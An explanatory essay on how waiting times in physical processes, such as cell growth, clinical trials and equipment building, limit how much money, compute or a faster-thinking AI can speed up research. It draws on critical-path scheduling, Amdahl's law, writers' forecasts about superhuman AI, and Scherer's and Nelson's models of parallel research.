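# Waiting time in physical processes as a limit on what money and compute can buy

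## What it means for time to be an input

In economics, an input is anything that production needs, such as labour, land, machines or materials. Calendar time is also an input. Cells take hours or days to divide, concrete hardens over weeks, and a trial of a heart drug has to run long enough to show whether patients have heart attacks. Extra money shortens some of these waits a great deal and others hardly at all. This difference matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because an AI system could do the thinking in a research project much faster than people do while these waits stay just as long.

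### Work, critical path and throughput

To develop a drug, for example, researchers look for a molecule involved in a disease and a compound that acts on it, then test the compound in cells and animals. They then run trials in people in three phases, and a regulator reviews the results. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives about six years for discovery, two to three for preclinical work, four to seven for the trials and six to twelve months for review. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to authorization for products that succeed: 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2, 3.3 in Phase 3 and 1.3 in review. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, cites around 95 months, or just under eight years, for the clinical stage and 31 months for the non-clinical stage. The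 estimates differ, but in each of them the trials alone take at least four years.

Those years measure serial wall-clock time (the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another), not the amount of work. If a hundred people spend ten years on a drug, the total work is a thousand person-years, but the serial time is ten years. Hiring more people reduces the serial time only if they can shorten a step that other steps are waiting for.

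Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, gave a method for finding those steps. Kelley came to the problem through the computer maker Remington Rand and Walker through the chemical company DuPont, which wanted better schedules for its engineering projects. They drew each job as an arrow between two events and gave it a duration. An event occurs once every job leading into it has finished, so its earliest time follows from the events before it:

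E(j) = max [E(i) + y(i,j)]

Here y(i,j) is the duration of the job that runs from event i to event j, and the maximum covers all the jobs that end at j. A second pass, backwards from the completion date, gives the latest time each event can occur without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it equals its duration. A chain of critical jobs from start to finish is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. Jobs that aren't critical have slack, which Kelley and Walker called float.

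Suppose a company takes two years to work out how to manufacture its drug, and does this during Phase 2, which takes 3.6 years. The manufacturing work then has 1.6 years of float. Doubling the manufacturing staff to finish in one year would not bring the drug to patients any sooner, but cutting a year from Phase 2 would bring it forward by a year. Once Phase 2 takes less than two years, manufacturing becomes critical and further cuts to Phase 2 save no more time. Early savings are a poor guide to later ones partly because shortening the critical path can shift it to other work.

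Kelley and Walker also counted deliveries as jobs, including deliveries of materials, plans and authorized funds. A delivery can set the finishing date even if nobody on the project is working during it.

A company can respond to a slow process by running many copies of it. If it develops ten drugs side by side, it may get ten times as many approvals, but each drug will still take 10.5 years. The time one item takes from start to finish is its latency, and the number of items finished per unit of time is throughput. In computing, the two have responded differently to investment. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared disks, memory, networks and processors over 20 to 25 years. Throughput, called bandwidth in computing, improved by 120 to 2,200 times, and latency by only 4 to 20 times. A disk from 2003 delivered data about 140 times as fast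 as one from 1983 but responded to a request only about eight times as fast.

Patterson gives several reasons why latency improves more slowly than bandwidth. More transistors and pins let a chip move more data at once, but a signal still has to cross the chip. Queues raise throughput by keeping equipment busy, but they make each item wait longer. The article version of the talk, excerpted in *Bountiful Bandwidth Lagging Latency* (2007), includes an anonymous saying from network engineers that money cures bandwidth problems, but the speed of light is fixed and "you can't bribe God". Computer hardware is only a loose guide to laboratories and factories. Still, hardware latency fell by as much as twentyfold, so a delay that is hard to shorten may still be possible to shorten.

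### When one input stays fixed

Diminishing returns set in when a producer adds more of one input while another stays the same. Teaching material from North Dakota State University gives the examples of a farmer who spreads more and more fertilizer on one acre and a baker who puts more flour through the same building. Each extra unit eventually adds less than the one before. The baker's building is fixed only because there is not enough time to change it. With more time the baker could enlarge it, and over a long enough period almost everything except time becomes adjustable.

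Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, treated time as the fixed input. They argued that firms find it hard to catch up with rivals partly because some assets accumulate poorly in a hurry. Their comic example is an English lord who tells an American visitor that his lawn took good soil, good seed, daily watering, and five centuries of upkeep. They also suggested that students in a one-year MBA programme may learn less than students in a two-year programme, even if the school doubles every input other than time. In research, they argued, spending at a steady rate over some period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long.

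It is still unclear how common the effect is. A later check, *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019), examined 459 oil and gas projects and found that going faster would have lowered the cost of about 88 percent of them.

Time differs from fertilizer and flour in more basic ways. No one can store it, so a laboratory that stands idle for a month can't use that month later, as it could use leftover steel. No one can copy it either, so a culture that needs ten months to grow won't be ready after one month, even if ten laboratories each grow one. Time also passes at the same rate for everyone. A mind that runs a hundred times faster can do a hundred times as much thinking in a year, but the cells in its experiment don't divide any faster.

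A firm can avoid a wait by buying a standing forest or a finished factory from someone who has already waited. Dierickx and Cool argued that many assets, such as customers' trust, have no market where a firm could buy them. Even where a market exists, a purchase only moves the asset from one owner to another. If the whole economy needs more factories than it has, it still has to wait for them to be built.

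### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for the effect of speeding up one part of a process comes from parallel computing. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, doubted that engineers could get large gains by joining many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed managed data, and this housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a special-purpose system might cut the housekeeping by half, but very probably not by two-thirds. The remaining housekeeping alone would limit the machine to about five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

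The 1967 paper has no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint point out. The usual statement of Amdahl's law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − f). If a fifth of the time cannot be shortened, the whole can become at most five times faster.

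Suppose a research project takes five years, with four spent thinking (reading, designing, analysing, writing) and one spent waiting on physical processes. The fraction f is then 0.8.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 | 4.8 |
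| 1,000 times faster | 0.004 | 1 | 1.004 | 4.98 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first tenfold gain in thinking speed saves 3.6 years, the next saves a little over four months, and the one after that saves about two weeks. As thinking gets faster, shortening the wait saves a larger share of the total time. Halving the wait would save six months, which is 10 percent of the original project. Once thinking is ten times faster, the same six months are 36 percent of the total, and more than any further increase in thinking speed could save.

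The formula rests on three assumptions that real projects only partly meet. The first is that thinking and waiting don't overlap. If researchers already do some of their thinking while an experiment runs, speeding up that part saves no time. The second is that the wait is fixed, although better thinking may show that an experiment is unnecessary. The third is that the task stays the same size. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note to the 2007 reprint, observed that with larger problems the sequential share can become negligible, which makes large numbers of processors very efficient. The equivalent in research is to run a much larger experiment in the same year of waiting, which increases the amount learned per year but doesn't produce the first result any sooner.

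Something like Amdahl's law may already be visible in science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, that they spend most of that time on more research, and that a backlog of untested hypotheses is growing. These are the scientists' own estimates. A backlog can come from a shortage of staff or equipment as easily as from slow physical processes, and the two causes call for different remedies.

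### What "it takes a year" can mean

People use the same phrase for four situations.

A time floor is the shortest time a step can take with a given method, however much anyone spends on it. Physics or biology may set this floor. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives the growth of cell lines and the completion of chemical reactions as examples of what laboratory automation "cannot rush". A robot can tend a culture overnight, which removes delays around the growth but doesn't make the cells grow faster.

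A step may also take a year because doing it faster would cost too much. Kelley and Walker distinguished a job's normal duration, at which its direct cost is lowest, from its crash duration, the shortest possible. Between the two, a manager can add workers or equipment or move from a five-day week to a seven-day one, and the cost rises as the duration falls. Space can limit how many workers a manager can add, even when there is money for more. In one of their examples, a manager would like to put ten men on a job in a place with room for five.

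When an experiment takes a year, most of that year is often spent waiting in a queue. If an experiment runs for a day after a six-month wait for the instrument, almost all of its lead time is queue time. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities. More facilities would shorten this wait. Paying to jump ahead helps the person who pays but delays somebody else, so it does little for science as a whole.

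Finally, some waiting comes from rules and habits, such as a committee that meets quarterly, a review period set in law, or a custom of finishing one study before planning the next. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that bureaucracy needlessly delays clinical trials. But he also thinks much of their slowness arises because most new drugs work only slightly, and small effects take large studies to measure. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei suggests that about two would have been enough. That is one person's judgement, and a rule that adds delay may also add safety. Still, the nine months show that at least some products need far less than the usual decade.

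Most real durations mix all four. An average Phase 3 trial takes 3.3 years, which includes finding patients, following them and analysing the data, under rules about how to do each. The average is therefore a poor guide to the shortest possible time. The fastest case on record is more useful, because the shortest possible time can't be longer than that, though it may be a good deal shorter.

The floor on waiting time also depends on the method. The Human Genome Project, an effort to sequence the human genome, was expected to take fifteen years. It finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment, according to *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The example is imperfect because many machines can read pieces of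 a genome at once, whereas adding incubators doesn't make a cell divide sooner. A closer example is Amodei's suggestion that researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. The animals would develop no faster, but the project would no longer have to wait for them. The new method would have its own floor and would first take time to develop.

### Rounds, round length and build time

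Much research proceeds in rounds. A round is a batch of experiments run at once, whose results the researchers see before they choose the next batch. Amodei describes the unavoidable part of scientific delay in these terms: experiments have a certain latency, and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. The researchers also need equipment, and someone may have to build it first. The rest of the analysis therefore uses a simple decomposition:

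total time ≈ (number of rounds × length of a round) + time to build what the rounds need

A round lasts from one decision to the next, including the time spent queueing for equipment, running the experiment, and interpreting the results. The formula is approximate because rounds vary in length and some building can continue during early rounds.

Suppose a project needs a year to build its apparatus and then six two-month rounds of experiments. Running twice as many experiments in each round saves no time unless it reduces the number of rounds needed. If it cuts the six rounds to three, the project finishes six months sooner. Halving either the length of each round or the build time would also save six months.

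The five-year project in the table had one year of waiting, but how much of that year could be saved depends on how it divides into rounds. If it consists of six two-month rounds, a better choice of experiments could remove several of them, whereas a single twelve-month experiment could be shortened only by a faster method. Drug trials are closer to the single long experiment. In the RAPS figures, three phases averaging about three years each account for 9.2 of the 10.5 years, and there is little to build because the hospitals that run them already exist. For a new factory, by contrast, nearly all of the time before the first product is build time.

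## The argument that physical waiting limits a superhuman AI

Several writers have argued that important parts of research and construction would stay slow even if an AI far more capable than people did all the thinking. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Important goals, such as a cure for a disease or a fusion power plant, need facts that nobody knows yet or objects that nobody has built yet.
2. Getting those facts and objects takes physical steps, and each step has a time floor.
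3. Some of the steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so they can't all happen at once.
4. More intelligence, more copies of the AI and more money do not lower the time floors or remove the dependent steps.
5. So beyond some point, extra resources buy little speed.

The first four statements are empirical, and the fifth follows from them. Anyone using the argument has to check the premises for each goal separately, because existing data may settle one question but not another. The fourth premise is partly true by definition, though, because a time floor is defined for a particular method. Most of the dispute is about whether a very capable AI would find another method with a lower floor, which is an empirical question.

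The four premises imply that a minimum time exists, but not how long it is. If a drug takes ten years to develop today and the minimum is eight, unlimited resources would save two years. If the minimum is two months, they could make development sixty times faster. Both cases fit the premises, so a forecast also needs an estimate of the minimum.

### Kelly on calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a blunt version of the argument in *Thinkism* in late 2008, saying that "not much" would happen the day after the first smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was answering people who expected a "singularity", an explosion of technological progress soon after such an AI. In one scenario he quotes, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories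 that make them. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines.

"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that no one could work out how the human body functions by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments have to produce it, and most experiments on living things take years, months or at least days. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

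Kelly also anticipated the reply that an AI could experiment inside a computer. He accepted that there would be simulations of atoms and cells, and that they could run much faster than the real processes. But researchers would have to test the simulations against real atoms and cells, which they could not speed up. Even if a simulated mouse lived its whole life in a minute, researchers would have to compare it with real mice that had grown old.

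This is a good point about the first use of a simulation, but it is weaker for later uses. Researchers don't have to repeat the comparison for every new question if the simulation proves reliable over a wide enough range. They may also be able to check the simulation against records of mice that died years ago, which takes no new waiting.

AI has since done part of what the protein scenario required. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and it won its creators a Nobel Prize. Laboratory work has not sped up in the same way. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that someone who predicts what a protein will do still has to make it and test it in a living system.

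Kelly gave no estimate of how long the waiting would last, and he expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. His examples are strong evidence against a transformation in two days, but they don't help much in deciding whether one would take five years or fifty.

### Amodei's forecast

In October 2024 Amodei set out a related view, which assumed an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence adds when the other things a task needs stay fixed.

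Amodei listed five things that could limit the returns to intelligence. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The others are the need for data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

One of these limits can turn into another. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The limit would then be the time it takes to build the accelerator. Human constraints, such as a review period set in law, limit only an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes an AI that would not break laws or harm people to save time.

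With these limits in mind, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, for three reasons:

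- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches by experiment.
- Many came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.
- Most don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once.

Amodei argues that getting 100 years of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive laboratory facilities. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 years in one, the two views are consistent if the limit is latency. A project that needs three one-year rounds can't finish within a year, however many other projects run beside it, but it and thousands of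 others can finish within ten. Amodei therefore thinks "massive parallelism" may be possible on top of an unavoidable delay.

For a drug that works very well, Amodei has in mind about a year from start to finish and "a few tries". Three to five tries would take three to five years, which leaves some of his 5 to 10 years for making the underlying discoveries and building equipment. These figures are consistent, but Amodei describes his inputs as guesses. Trials and review currently take an average of 10.5 years. Finishing in one year would require a drug with effects large enough to show up quickly and a regulator willing to move fast.

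Amodei expects the limits to hold an AI back heavily at first, and the AI then to find more and more ways around them, for example by inventing instruments or improving the system of clinical trials. He therefore accepts the fourth premise for the first few years but mostly rejects it for the longer run, with the laws of physics as the main exception.

Others doubt Amodei's estimate of the size of the effect. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech, agrees with the direction of such forecasts but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their magnitude. In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter thought him too cautious. The commenter did not see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks would remain unavoidable after AI had put more intellectual labour into them than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Another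 suggested that human-like robots would speed up real experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. That figure can't apply to an experiment that consists mostly of waiting for cells to grow.

### Replacing tests with thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn about superhuman AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they begin by granting part of the argument. They give the analogy of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. Replacing the horse with a car, however fast, could not cut the trip below an hour, which is in effect another case of Amdahl's law.

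Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the analogy makes the problem look worse than it is. A faster car doesn't shorten the hour in the shop, but better thinking can reduce the need for tests. A shopper who thinks ahead can write a better list, or notice that dinner is already in the cupboard. They give six ways an AI could do something similar in research. All six challenge the fourth premise, because in each of them thinking replaces some of the waiting. Each also casts doubt on one of the earlier premises.

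| What the AI does | Premise under pressure | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks harder about data that already exist | The goal needs new facts | The data rule out the wrong answers |
| Builds something that works under all of its ten best guesses | The goal needs new facts | The truth is among the guesses, and one design can cover them all |
| Finds a faster test that is about as reliable | Each step has a time floor | The fast test predicts what the slow one would show |
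| Builds devices that run the experiments faster | Each step has a time floor | The devices don't take longer to build than they save |
| Runs many quick, less reliable tests side by side | Each step has a time floor | The tests don't all err in the same direction |
| Runs many complicated tests at once and untangles the results | Steps must follow one another | The AI can pose the questions in advance |

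The first idea has some support from history. Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, gives several cases in which people had the pieces of a discovery for centuries without putting them together. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but microscopes and telescopes came much later. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, used about 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the sun, moon and planets. Nobody built anything of similar complexity for another 1,400 years. Anissimov also notes that a specialised mind can need very little information. In one experiment, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels.

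Amodei's CRISPR example also supports the conclusion that better thinkers could get more out of existing knowledge, but none of these examples shows how much more. People notice a missed discovery only after someone has made it, so a list of missed discoveries leaves out the questions that no amount of thought could have answered from the data of the time. The participants who recognised Napoleon had seen many pictures of him before, while a researcher studying an unknown disease has no such examples to draw on.

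Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software engineers with engineers who build space probes. Software engineers can change a program cheaply, so they release versions that don't quite work and fix them later. Probe engineers can't do that, so they spend much longer getting the design right. They pack in as many experiments as they can and include general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth when someone has a new idea. So people already replace tests with thought when tests are expensive, and a mind that thinks very fast would have more reason to do so. But probe engineers also rely on parts and materials that other people have tested thoroughly on the ground, and there is much less tested knowledge of that kind for a new biological mechanism.

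People commonly build for several possibilities at once on a small scale. An engineer who is unsure of the soil under a bridge can make the foundations deeper and skip some of the surveys, which uses more material but saves time. This approach works less well when the possibilities require incompatible actions, as when one theory of a disease implies stimulating the immune system and another implies suppressing it.

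Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could get around minimum waiting times by changing the experimental equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs separately from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genetic code to make them all. It might also design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that it could direct an experiment without waiting for people to carry out instructions. Anissimov proposes networks of chemicals that imitate a cell's processes but run faster, and sensors good enough for researchers to learn as much from ten cells as they now do from a million. An AI would have to develop these proposed inventions before they saved any time. Radio-controlled bacteria would remove the delay between instructions, but they would still grow at the usual rate for bacteria.

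Quick, unreliable tests can together give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If each test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70 percent of the time, the majority of 25 independent tests is right about 98 percent of the time. Running more tests doesn't remove an error they all share. If a drug works in mice but not in people, mouse experiments will probably all give the same wrong answer about people, whether there are 25 of them or 2,500.

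Researchers can run complicated tests together, which weakens the premise that steps must follow one another. Trying ten changes one at a time, at two months each, takes 20 months, but trying many combinations at once might take only two, if the analysis can separate the effects. Anissimov describes a screening machine that already performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. The machine doesn't make any single reaction faster, but it can reduce the number of rounds needed when researchers know beforehand what they want to vary. It helps less when the first result leads to a question that nobody anticipated.

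Anissimov also cites the Second World War as evidence that resources can speed up innovation even while physical processes run at their usual rates. He credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before. The guess is generous, since work on radar and jet engines began before the war. Still, much of the speed came from government money, staff and urgency, so peacetime research was evidently taking much longer than physical processes required. That is a reason to doubt that today's durations are minimums, but it doesn't show that the war reduced the minimums.

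Anissimov goes too far when he suggests that AI could surpass calendar time altogether, with a calendar in microseconds. Elsewhere in the essay, he accepts that real experiments will have to verify an AI's models. He argues that the AI can then reuse the verified parts at computer speed. This is his best answer to Kelly, and it depends on how much of a new problem consists of already verified parts.

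### What 637 scientists reported

If thinking gets cheaper while testing stays slow, untested ideas should pile up. A September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues is one of the first attempts to check whether this is happening. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in fields from physics to the social sciences. They also studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

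About 41 percent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said that it had shrunk. According to Hall, about 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, adds that the backlog question called for a comparison with three years earlier. It also reports that 24 percent of scientists overall, and 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering, named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint. This was the most common answer, though about three-quarters of the scientists named something else.

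The direction of these answers fits the argument about physical waiting, but the survey has limits as evidence. Participants came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented, as Hall notes. The scientists judged from memory, without a count, how their backlogs of hypotheses had changed. The survey also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seem worth considering, but this was an impression. Better thinking could weed out poor hypotheses and shorten the backlogs without experiments.

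A backlog can grow even while testing speeds up. In Sina's example, a group used to have ten promising ideas a month and test eight of them. With AI, it has 100 ideas and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by 90 ideas a month instead of two, although it tests 25 percent more ideas than before.

The backlog in the survey is better evidence of a shortage of staff and equipment, which spending can relieve, than of a long minimum wait for each result. Even if each test took a year, no backlog would form if laboratories could start as many tests as they liked, because every new hypothesis would go straight into a test.

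Automation could relieve some of the shortage. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. These obstacles could shrink as robots improve and get cheaper, so they don't set a minimum time for experiments either.

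Records of what scientists do with AI don't rely on scientists' memory, but they cover only work done on a computer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, which supports the idea that AI has so far mainly sped up desk work. A better test of the argument would use laboratory logs, which could show how long each sample waited for an instrument, how long the instrument ran, and how long the result sat before someone acted on it.

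### Where the sides really differ

Kelly, Amodei, Anissimov, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect a very capable AI to speed up research, and all accept that it would need some physical experiments. They disagree about how many rounds of experiments it would need, how long each round would take and how long the equipment would take to build. Seemingly modest differences in these three quantities produce very different forecasts. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from these writers.

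| Case | Rounds | Length of a round | Build time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 2 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| Middle | 4 | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| Fast | 2 | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |

Kelly's position on the number of rounds is close to the slow case, since he expected a goal such as immortality to take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Amodei's "few tries" is close to the middle case. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could sometimes skip the tests entirely. Anissimov suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but this would save calendar time only if the thousand had to run one after another. If they could all run in the same month, the smarter researcher would save money and materials but still wait the month.

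If researchers have to see whether an ageing treatment makes people live longer, each round of experiments takes decades, so progress would be slow even if they chose every experiment perfectly. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would show an effect much sooner. Anissimov hopes to repair the damage of ageing as it accumulates, without fully understanding the cells, and success might also be visible sooner. Both proposals rely on a quicker measurement, so both need some evidence that the quick result predicts a longer life.

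Equipment matters most when the other two quantities are small. In the slow case, building takes five of the 25 years, and halving that time would save only a tenth of the total. In the fast case, building takes four of the six months. An AI that was very good at avoiding experiments would therefore spend most of its time waiting for instruments, laboratories and factories. It could design better machines for building them, but it would have to make the first of those machines with existing ones.

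## What paying more to finish sooner buys

A manager can often pay to finish a project sooner. Economists call the relation between a project's speed and its expected cost the time-cost curve. In Kelley and Walker's crash schedules, the manager moves a project along this curve by putting more workers or equipment on a job. When nobody knows which solution will work, the manager can also pay to try several at once.

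### Trying several approaches at once

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), the economist F. M. Scherer worked out what such attempts cost a hypothetical team with N possible approaches to a technical problem. Each approach costs M, takes exactly one period, and works with probability p, independently of the others. The team needs only one success.

Let q = 1 − p be the chance that an approach fails. All N fail with probability q^N, so the chance that at least one works is:

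P = 1 − q^N

In Scherer's example, each of ten approaches has a 20 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. The schedule doesn't change this chance, but running some approaches later can reduce the cost, because the team can cancel them if an earlier one succeeds.

Suppose the team splits the approaches evenly over T periods. Each batch then contains N/T approaches and costs NM/T. The team always pays for the first batch. It pays for the second only if everything in the first failed, which has probability q^(N/T), and for the third only if both earlier batches failed, which has probability q^(2N/T). The expected cost is therefore:

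E(C) = (NM/T) × [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … + q^((T−1)N/T)]

The sum in square brackets is also the expected number of periods, because a period counts only if the team reaches it. The count ends when one approach works or all ten have failed.

With two batches of five, the team needs the second batch with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The expected time is 1.33 periods and the expected cost is 5M × 1.33, or about 6.6M. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

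| Schedule | Longest possible time (periods) | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1 | 1 | 10M |
| Two batches of five | 2 | 1.3 | 6.6M |
| Five batches of two | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0M |
| One at a time | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5M |

Each period saved costs more as you move up the table. Going from single approaches to pairs saves two periods on average for an extra 0.5M, or about 0.25M per period saved. Going from pairs to batches of five costs about 1.5M per period saved, and going from there to all ten at once costs about 10M. Scherer proved that the cost curve is convex, meaning it steepens in this way, whenever the team spreads its approaches evenly. Running fewer approaches early and more later is slightly cheaper than an even spread, because the later ones may never be needed, but it saved only 3.3 percent in Scherer's example with 60 approaches over six periods.

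The premium for speed also depends on how sure the team wants to be of success. Scherer found that running everything at once cost about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods if the team wanted a 99 percent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much if it accepted a 50 percent chance.

No schedule takes less than one period, so once all the approaches run at the same time, spending more can only raise the chance of success. If the team runs 20 approaches at once, it pays 20M and its chance rises from 89 to 99 percent, but the result arrives no sooner.

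Better judgement can save time in this model without any parallel work. If the team's approaches each had a 50 percent chance of working, three of them would give about the same overall chance as the original ten. On average, running those three one at a time would take 1.75 periods instead of 4.5 and cost 1.75M. So a team with better ideas gains less from paying for speed, though it too needs at least one period to finish.

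### How much speed is worth buying

Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on what the team gains by succeeding earlier. Suppose a successful project yields a steady benefit in every later period. Compared with two batches of five, running all ten approaches at once brings success forward by one period in 22 percent of cases and costs 3.4M more on average. The extra cost is worth paying if a period of benefits is worth more than about 15M. This threshold is higher than the 10M above because some of the time saved only lets the team learn sooner that all ten approaches have failed. Running approaches in pairs instead of one at a time is worth the extra cost once a period of benefits is worth about a third of M.

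Scherer concluded that, in general, larger benefits justify trying more approaches in each period. A government that expects an enormous benefit from a new technology would therefore be right to pay for many approaches that turn out to be unnecessary, while a small university laboratory might do better to try one approach at a time.

Even for valuable projects, spreading the work over time is often better than running everything at once. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) calculated the most profitable schedules for approaches that each cost $1,000 and had a 1 percent chance of working. Success would bring in $25,000 a year through year 25. If all the work had to happen in the first year, the best plan was to try 108 approaches, with a 66 percent chance of success. With two years available, the best plan was to try up to 174, half in each year, with an 83 percent chance of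 success and an expected time of 1.42 years. The two-year plan was substantially more profitable, but a third or fourth year added little.

These calculations assume that the team learns nothing from a failure. If it does learn something, waiting becomes more attractive. Suppose the failure of the first five approaches in the original example raises the chance of each later one from 20 to 30 percent. Three more approaches, instead of five, would then be enough for an overall chance of 0.89, and the expected cost would fall from 6.6M to 6.0M. A team that runs everything in the first period can't use what it learns this way. If the team can't design the second batch until it sees the results of the first, the shortest possible project takes two periods.

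Parallel approaches can also help one another, for example by sharing expensive equipment or ideas. Scherer accepted that this might make a very slow schedule more expensive than a moderately fast one. But he doubted the effect was strong enough to make speed cheap in general, partly because learning from earlier results probably helps more than exchanging ideas between approaches running at the same time.

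The assumption that approaches succeed or fail independently matters more for anyone hoping to buy speed with a very large budget. Scherer warned that parallel projects inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour. If all the projects depend on an idea that has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and none can work if it is, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 70 percent, even with a thousand approaches. Many copies of one AI system could be limited in the same way if they all make the same mistakes.

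### Nelson's case for parallel development

Before Scherer's model, Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, had argued that parallel work could be cheap as well as fast. RAND was a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, which had to choose among aircraft and missile designs before anyone knew which would perform well. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) proposed running competing projects during the early, cheaper stages and then choosing between them.

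Scherer recounts a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. Building and testing a prototype fighter costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops one of the good designs, or a poor one if none is good.

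| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

In Nelson's calculation, building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent, which cuts the expected cost of later development by $12 million. A third adds $2.8 million to the total and saves about four months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made three the best number.

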